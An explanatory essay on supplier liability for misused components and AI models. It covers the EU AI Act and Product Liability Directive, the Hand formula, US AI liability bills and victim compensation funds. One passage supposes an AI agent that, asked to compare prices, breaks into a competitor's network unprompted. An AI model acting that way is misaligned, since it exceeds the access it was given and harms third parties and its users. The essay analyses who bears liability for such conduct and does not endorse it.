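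The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether or not the weights are open, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, providers should use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and may take into account how they release the model. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

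People who modify a model can become providers too, but only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines count a change as significant when it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

A rough formula shows how high that threshold is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

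A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, just over the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹, or one part in 200,000. A hospital that adapts the model to its medical notes is therefore nowhere near becoming a provider, which is reasonable, but neither is somebody who uses the same amount of computing power to make the model more dangerous. Criminal law may still apply to that person, but the police would have to find them. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled. In practice, the last test the Act can require before such a modification is the one the original developer runs before publishing the weights.

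## How much care each supplier owes

A developer could always test a model for another month, and Marta could always ask another question about an order. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. Judges and juries decide case by case what those precautions are, though one American judge expressed the test as a formula.

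### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand held that the owner should have had somebody on board during working hours.

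Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more exact to compare the burden with the expected harm prevented:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chipmaker's products will contribute to a $100 million harm. Proper checks on its distributors would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4%. The checks would prevent 6% × $100 million = $6 million of expected harm, which is more than they cost, so the company owes them. If they cut the chance only to 9%, they would prevent $1 million of expected harm, which is less than they cost, and the company would not owe them.

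The cost of each further precaution should be compared with the additional harm it prevents. After making the checks, the chipmaker might spend another $3 million on tracing every batch, which cuts the chance from 4% to 2%. The tracing prevents only $2 million of additional harm, so the company owes the checks but not the tracing, even though the two together cost $5 million and prevent $8 million of harm.

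The burden should include what honest customers lose, such as privacy or a refused order. Some checks are still cheap for what they achieve. The large parts seller in the earlier example spent about 2,500 hours questioning flagged orders and turned away 72 diverters. At $40 an hour, that is about $1,400 per diverter. If half of them bought the parts elsewhere, the cost would be about $2,800 for each one stopped, which is still very little compared with the cost of an injury.

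But substitution can change the result. If other sellers replaced three-quarters of the chips that the chipmaker kept from Russia, its checks, which cost $2 million, might prevent only $1.5 million of harm, and on these figures it wouldn't owe them. If every chipmaker ran similar checks and other sellers replaced only half the chips, the same $2 million of checks would prevent $3 million of harm. A standard for the whole industry can therefore justify a precaution that no company would owe on its own.

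Suppliers also can't define reasonable care by pointing to what their competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, only one of the ten models had a report that mentioned testing after hostile fine-tuning, but the fact that such reports are rare doesn't show that the developers of the other nine took reasonable care.

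### Unknown probabilities and catastrophes

A supplier rarely knows the probability of misuse, but it can work out how much a precaution would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. A $2 million precaution against a $100 million harm is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that harm by more than two percentage points. People who can't agree on the exact reduction may still agree on whether it exceeds two points.

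If they can't, finding out may itself be a precaution. Suppose the reduction is equally likely to be five points or one. Buying the precaution immediately gives an average net gain of $1 million. If the company first spends $100,000 on a study that reveals the true figure, it can buy the precaution only if the reduction is five points, which raises the average net gain to $1.4 million. On these numbers, a supplier who says nobody knows the risk has a reason to commission the study.

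This approach works badly for catastrophes because no past record can show how much a precaution reduces the risk. For a model that might contribute to a $1 trillion pandemic, a $2 million precaution is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the pandemic by more than two in a million. An expert who thinks it cuts the chance by one in 10,000 would value it at $100 million, while one who thinks the reduction is one in 10 million would value it at $100,000. Cheap precautions, such as filtering dangerous biology out of training data, are easier to justify under such uncertainty.

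Some judges also reject the idea that a company may create a serious danger for strangers because removing it would be expensive. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Britain's House of Lords ruled for the club because balls had gone that far only about six times in 30 years. But Lord Reid said he would not have considered the cost of precautions if the risk had been substantial. In his view, if people couldn't play cricket there without such a risk, they shouldn't play there at all. His approach suits severe harms better than Hand's formula, although a judge still has to decide when a risk is substantial.

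Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is catastrophic. A company with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion of harm. Suppose a precaution costing $2 million would cut the chance of that harm by one in 10,000. On average, it would save the public $100 million but save the company only $100,000, so the fear of being sued wouldn't persuade the company to pay for it. Governments have to require such precautions in advance, or make companies carry enough insurance.

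### Dividing the duty

The Hand formula can show that a precaution is worthwhile without showing who should take it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If tracing every motor would cost the maker $5 million, and a distributor could stop the same diversions for $500,000 by checking new customers, the distributor should do the checking.

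Read literally, the principle points to the builder and the user, who could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking anyone. They deserve most of the blame, and criminal law rightly targets them first. But they want the harm to happen, and investigators often can't find them. Among everyone else, the cheapest avoider is sometimes the state. US officials who already know that a trading company is a front can warn its suppliers by letter, while each supplier would have to pay for an expensive investigation to learn this.

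Sometimes no supplier can prevent the harm alone. A distributor knows who placed an order, and the maker may know why the order is suspicious. If the maker's batch records and the distributor's customer checks achieve little separately but work well together, both companies owe their part, and neither should be excused because the other failed.

Under strict liability, a supplier pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The chipmaker that cut its risk to 4% still leaves $4 million of expected harm. Strict liability makes the company bear that loss, which would fall on the victims under a negligence rule. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that the choice of rule also affects how much a company sells. If the chipmaker earns only $3 million from the product, strict liability would lead it to stop selling, because the expected harm it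 would have to pay for is greater than its earnings.

That result is good if the chipmaker's earnings reflect most of the product's value, but it can be bad for free products. A developer might earn nothing from an open-weight model that is worth $20 million to its users and causes $4 million of expected harm. Strict liability would discourage its release even though the benefit is five times the harm.

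The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, base a company's responsibility on how it is involved in a harm. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help to remedy the harm. A company that hasn't contributed to a harm but is "directly linked" to it through a business relationship should use its influence over its business partners to prevent the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it doesn't have to compensate the victims.

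A chipmaker whose part reaches a missile through several traders would usually be only directly linked to the harm. It would be expected to warn its distributors, ask them for records and drop those that refuse. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it, depending partly on what it knew and how seriously it tried to prevent the harm. By the same reasoning, a chipmaker that ignores repeated warnings about one distributor could be contributing to the harm and owe compensation. The principles are not binding law, and each company makes the first judgement about its own involvement. But they set out steps for a supplier to take even when it did not cause the harm and is not legally liable for it.

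### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union imposes liability for defective products without requiring fault, and its new directive explicitly extends this to software from 9 December 2026. The directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December and left the old law in force for those marketed before that date, so neither law covered products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December.

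The maker of a defective component is not liable if the fault in the finished product comes from that product's design or from the instructions the component maker received. If the component maker and the product maker are both liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The developer of a faulty AI model and the maker of a medical device that contains it could therefore both be liable. But a drone motor that works as specified is not defective, regardless of what the drone carries.

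AI misuse raises a harder question about what counts as a defect. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child. Another passage describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", so a court could conclude that it excludes fraud and bomb-making. But that passage concerns products that obviously malfunction, so a claimant could still argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse certain requests.

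Under the rule on third parties, if a criminal exploits a security flaw in a drone and crashes it into someone, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal. But the victim first has to prove that the flaw made the drone defective, so the rule doesn't help someone whom a criminal injures with a drone that works as it should.

Claimants do get help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Rules like these might have helped the Ukrainians in Texas obtain the chipmakers' sales records, though a working chip still wouldn't have counted as defective.

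The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the victim of an AI-written scam can't use it to recover her savings. It also excludes internet access services, so a Starlink terminal is a product, but the connection it depends on does not count as part of that product.

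Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository doesn't count as commercial by itself, and non-profit organisations usually qualify for the exemption. Charging a price does count as commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. If a company builds volunteers' code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code. For example, a drone manufacturer that installs ArduPilot would be liable for defects in it.

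The exemption is less useful to a large AI developer. Products that a business supplies for free can still be commercial, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would struggle to qualify. It might argue instead that weights are information, which the directive excludes along with e-books and "mere source code". That argument seems weak, because weights run as part of a working program, but no court has ruled on it under the new rules.

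Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A firm that removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could therefore be liable for it, but a hobbyist who did the same and gave the model away probably would not be. By default, a modification counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. Read literally, this could keep a developer responsible for tampering that it had predicted, which would penalize careful risk assessment.

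EU law has no equivalent rules for proving that an AI company was careless. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving the rules, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But an exploding charger is a defective product, which the new Product Liability Directive already covers. Scam victims need additional rules more, because the chatbot that wrote the scam letter may not have been defective.

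### US proposals on AI liability

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the article by Eastland, reports that courts have few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user who gives a model its instructions.

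Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this, none of which is law.

| Proposal | What it would do about liability or care |
|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Impose a duty of care on AI companies |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers |
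| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

The duty of care is closest to Hand's approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same draft would override state AI laws, so a national standard could replace stricter local ones. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the hacking bill, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act as addressing harm that developers' AI agents cause.

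The SAFE AI Act has drawn the most attention. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) consider it the strongest of three major bills and call its liability rules ambitious. In November its sponsors had emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so the liability rules matter more to people who have suffered a loss.

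Those rules concern a model's own unintended actions rather than misuse by its users. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to compare prices and the agent breaks into a competitor's network to do it. The customer didn't want a break-in, so the developer may be the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, along with whoever gave the agent its access. If a criminal orders the break-in, the criminal is the obvious wrongdoer, and the developer's responsibility depends on how well it guarded against such people. Liability without fault is easier to justify when the agent breaks in unprompted than when a criminal tells it to.

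The hacking bill may go further. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, what appears to be the same proposal covers the misuse of AI models and applies to both makers and users. But the senators still seem mainly concerned with agents that act on their own. Most of the current American debate is therefore about a different problem from the one a motor maker faces.

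### Comparing the five kinds of supply

The table rates each kind of supply on the factors that affect how much care its supplier owes. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Kind of supply | Severity of misuse | Retained control | Ease of substitution | Cost of precaution | Chance to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Fraud to mass-casualty weapons, depending on ability | High | Moderate; easy if open models are as good | Moderate, including lost privacy | Good |
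| Satellite terminal that needs a live service | Long-range drone strikes | High | Difficult | Moderate; honest users may lose service | Good |
| Networked device that takes updates | Battlefield attacks | Partial | Moderate | Low for updates, high for a secure kill switch | Partial |
| Chip or motor | One grenade attack to a missile strike | Low | Easy for motors, harder for some chips | Low for refusing a suspicious order, high for tracing every part | Later shipments only |
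| Open-weight model | As for hosted models, without outside safeguards | Almost none | Easy if equal models are public, otherwise difficult | High: testing, filtering and delay | Almost none |

In the Hand formula, severity is L and the burden of precaution is B. Easy substitution lowers the benefit of a precaution, because a misuser can go elsewhere. The supplier's control after supplying the component and its chance to correct a mistake mostly determine when it should act. SpaceX could rely partly on monitoring because it could disconnect a terminal later, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same because it can't withdraw the weights once they are released.

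Products in the same row don't all justify the same effort. Advanced AI chips are valuable enough to track after delivery. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren recently questioned whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed, a firm suspected of diverting them to China. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. It would be unreasonable to expect Marta to track her motors after delivery, but she can easily refuse an order she has good reason to suspect.

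### Testing the analogy between parts and weights

The developer of an open-weight model might defend itself by comparing the model to a drone motor. A motor maker that sells openly, with no reason to suspect the buyer, isn't to blame if the buyer uses the motor in a grenade attack. The developer doesn't know who will misuse the weights it publishes either, so it might conclude that it isn't to blame.

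The comparison is sound in some ways. Most users of each product use it lawfully, neither supplier can see the final use, and both can know that some users will misuse the product without knowing which ones. But four differences affect how much care each supplier owes.

**Copying.** Checking customers does less to prevent misuse of model weights than of motors, because anyone the developer refuses can get an identical copy from someone else. Precautions before release are better value for weights, because their cost doesn't rise with the number of copies. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month, so a $2 million safety test, spread over one month's downloads, would cost less than 70 cents per download. Marta's costs would recur, since a $1 check on each motor would cost her $10,000 a year.

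The maker of a motor can list most of the dangerous things someone might attach to it. A single AI model can help with fraud, hacking and biological weapons, so its developer has to add up the expected harm from all of them. The total can be large even if the risk in each field is small. Because a model has so many uses, some precautions also hurt honest users. Filtering out hacking skill, for example, also removes programming skill they want. The developer should look for precautions that fit each danger instead of weakening the whole model.

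A supplier has more chances to reduce harm when misusers must keep buying its product. An attack drone destroys its motor, so a drone factory needs new motors every month, and a motor maker that discovers a diversion in June can still reduce the harm in July. An open-weight model doesn't wear out, so its developer loses this opportunity once the weights are released. Chip suppliers and data centres keep some of it, because the hardware that runs models wears out and people who rent it need continued access. Misusers may also want newer models, which gives the developer another chance to be careful, but only with the next release.

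**Alteration.** A builder can overload a motor or rewind its coils, but physics limits how much more he can get from it. Retraining can change a model much more, and one person can share the retrained model with everyone. Drone software is closer to a model, because one person's method of removing DJI's flight limits worked on many aircraft. A motor maker can reasonably test only the motor it sells, but a model developer also owes tests of what its model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

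Because of these differences, the defence fails for a model that would give many people a dangerous new ability. The differences matter much less for a small model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download. Its copies may be permanent, but because copies of rival models are too, any precaution would be expected to prevent very little harm.

### Small makers and volunteers

Wide duties can hurt small suppliers most. A compliance officer who costs $100,000 a year would add $10 to the cost of each of Marta's 10,000 motors, but only one cent for a company that sells 10 million. If the law required both suppliers to hire one, Marta would probably close and her customers would buy from the larger company, which might not make anyone safer.

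The Hand formula already answers part of this objection, because a small seller usually causes less expected harm and so owes fewer costly precautions. Marta can search a free government blacklist, and questioning the 100 or so odd-looking orders she gets each year would take about 50 hours. The small size of her business would not excuse her for ignoring a police warning, since acting on it would cost her only the sale. Large distributors and governments can do work that small makers can't, such as tracing front companies, and share the results.

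The EU also lets a small software firm agree with a manufacturer that, if the firm's component proves defective, the manufacturer won't reclaim from the firm any compensation it has paid to victims. The agreement doesn't limit what victims can claim from the firm, so it mainly helps when the manufacturer has already paid them.

Volunteers need stronger protection, since few people would contribute to free software if they could lose their homes over one bug. It is sensible to exempt them and make commercial users of their code pay for the harm it causes, because those companies earn money from the code and can test it in their own products. But whether someone works for money is a poor guide to how dangerous the work is. A volunteer who strips the safeguards from a powerful model and posts it for free may do more harm than most companies. For the few most capable models, duties should depend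 on what the model can do, regardless of who releases it, though these duties can still be light for someone who only fixes a bug or translates the documentation.

### Victims without a remedy

Narrow duties can also leave an injured person without compensation when everyone in the supply chain has a good defence. A woman in Kherson injured by a drone can't realistically collect damages from its pilot, and she may never learn who built it. She can't collect from the motor maker either if it was careful, or if its carelessness made no provable difference.

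Making suppliers pay regardless of fault would help her only if she could identify them. International nuclear conventions avoid this problem by making a plant's operator liable for an accident even if a supplier's part caused it. They also require the operator to have insurance or other financial cover. Victims know whom to claim from, and they can't sue the component makers. This works because a nuclear plant, unlike an improvised drone, has one licensed operator who is easy to find.

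A compensation fund is more practical, because it can pay victims without anyone having to decide which supplier was at fault. Since the late 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines through a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. The EU's new directive lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who can't recover damages from anyone liable. Those schemes wouldn't cover people injured by a weapon whose motor had no defect, so governments would need a separate scheme for misuse.

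A levy could add a lot to the price of cheap parts. If one motor in 2,000 ends up in a weapon, and each of those motors accounts for an average of $10,000 of harm, the levy would have to be $5 a motor. Free model downloads have no price to tax, though a government could charge large developers according to their revenue. Careful and careless suppliers would also pay the same flat levy, so the fund would need the power to recover money from suppliers that had ignored clear warnings.

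The state that launched the attack should be the first to compensate war victims. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register in The Hague to record claims for damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the register doesn't pay them. A fund financed partly by suppliers could pay some compensation sooner and try to recover the money from Russia later.
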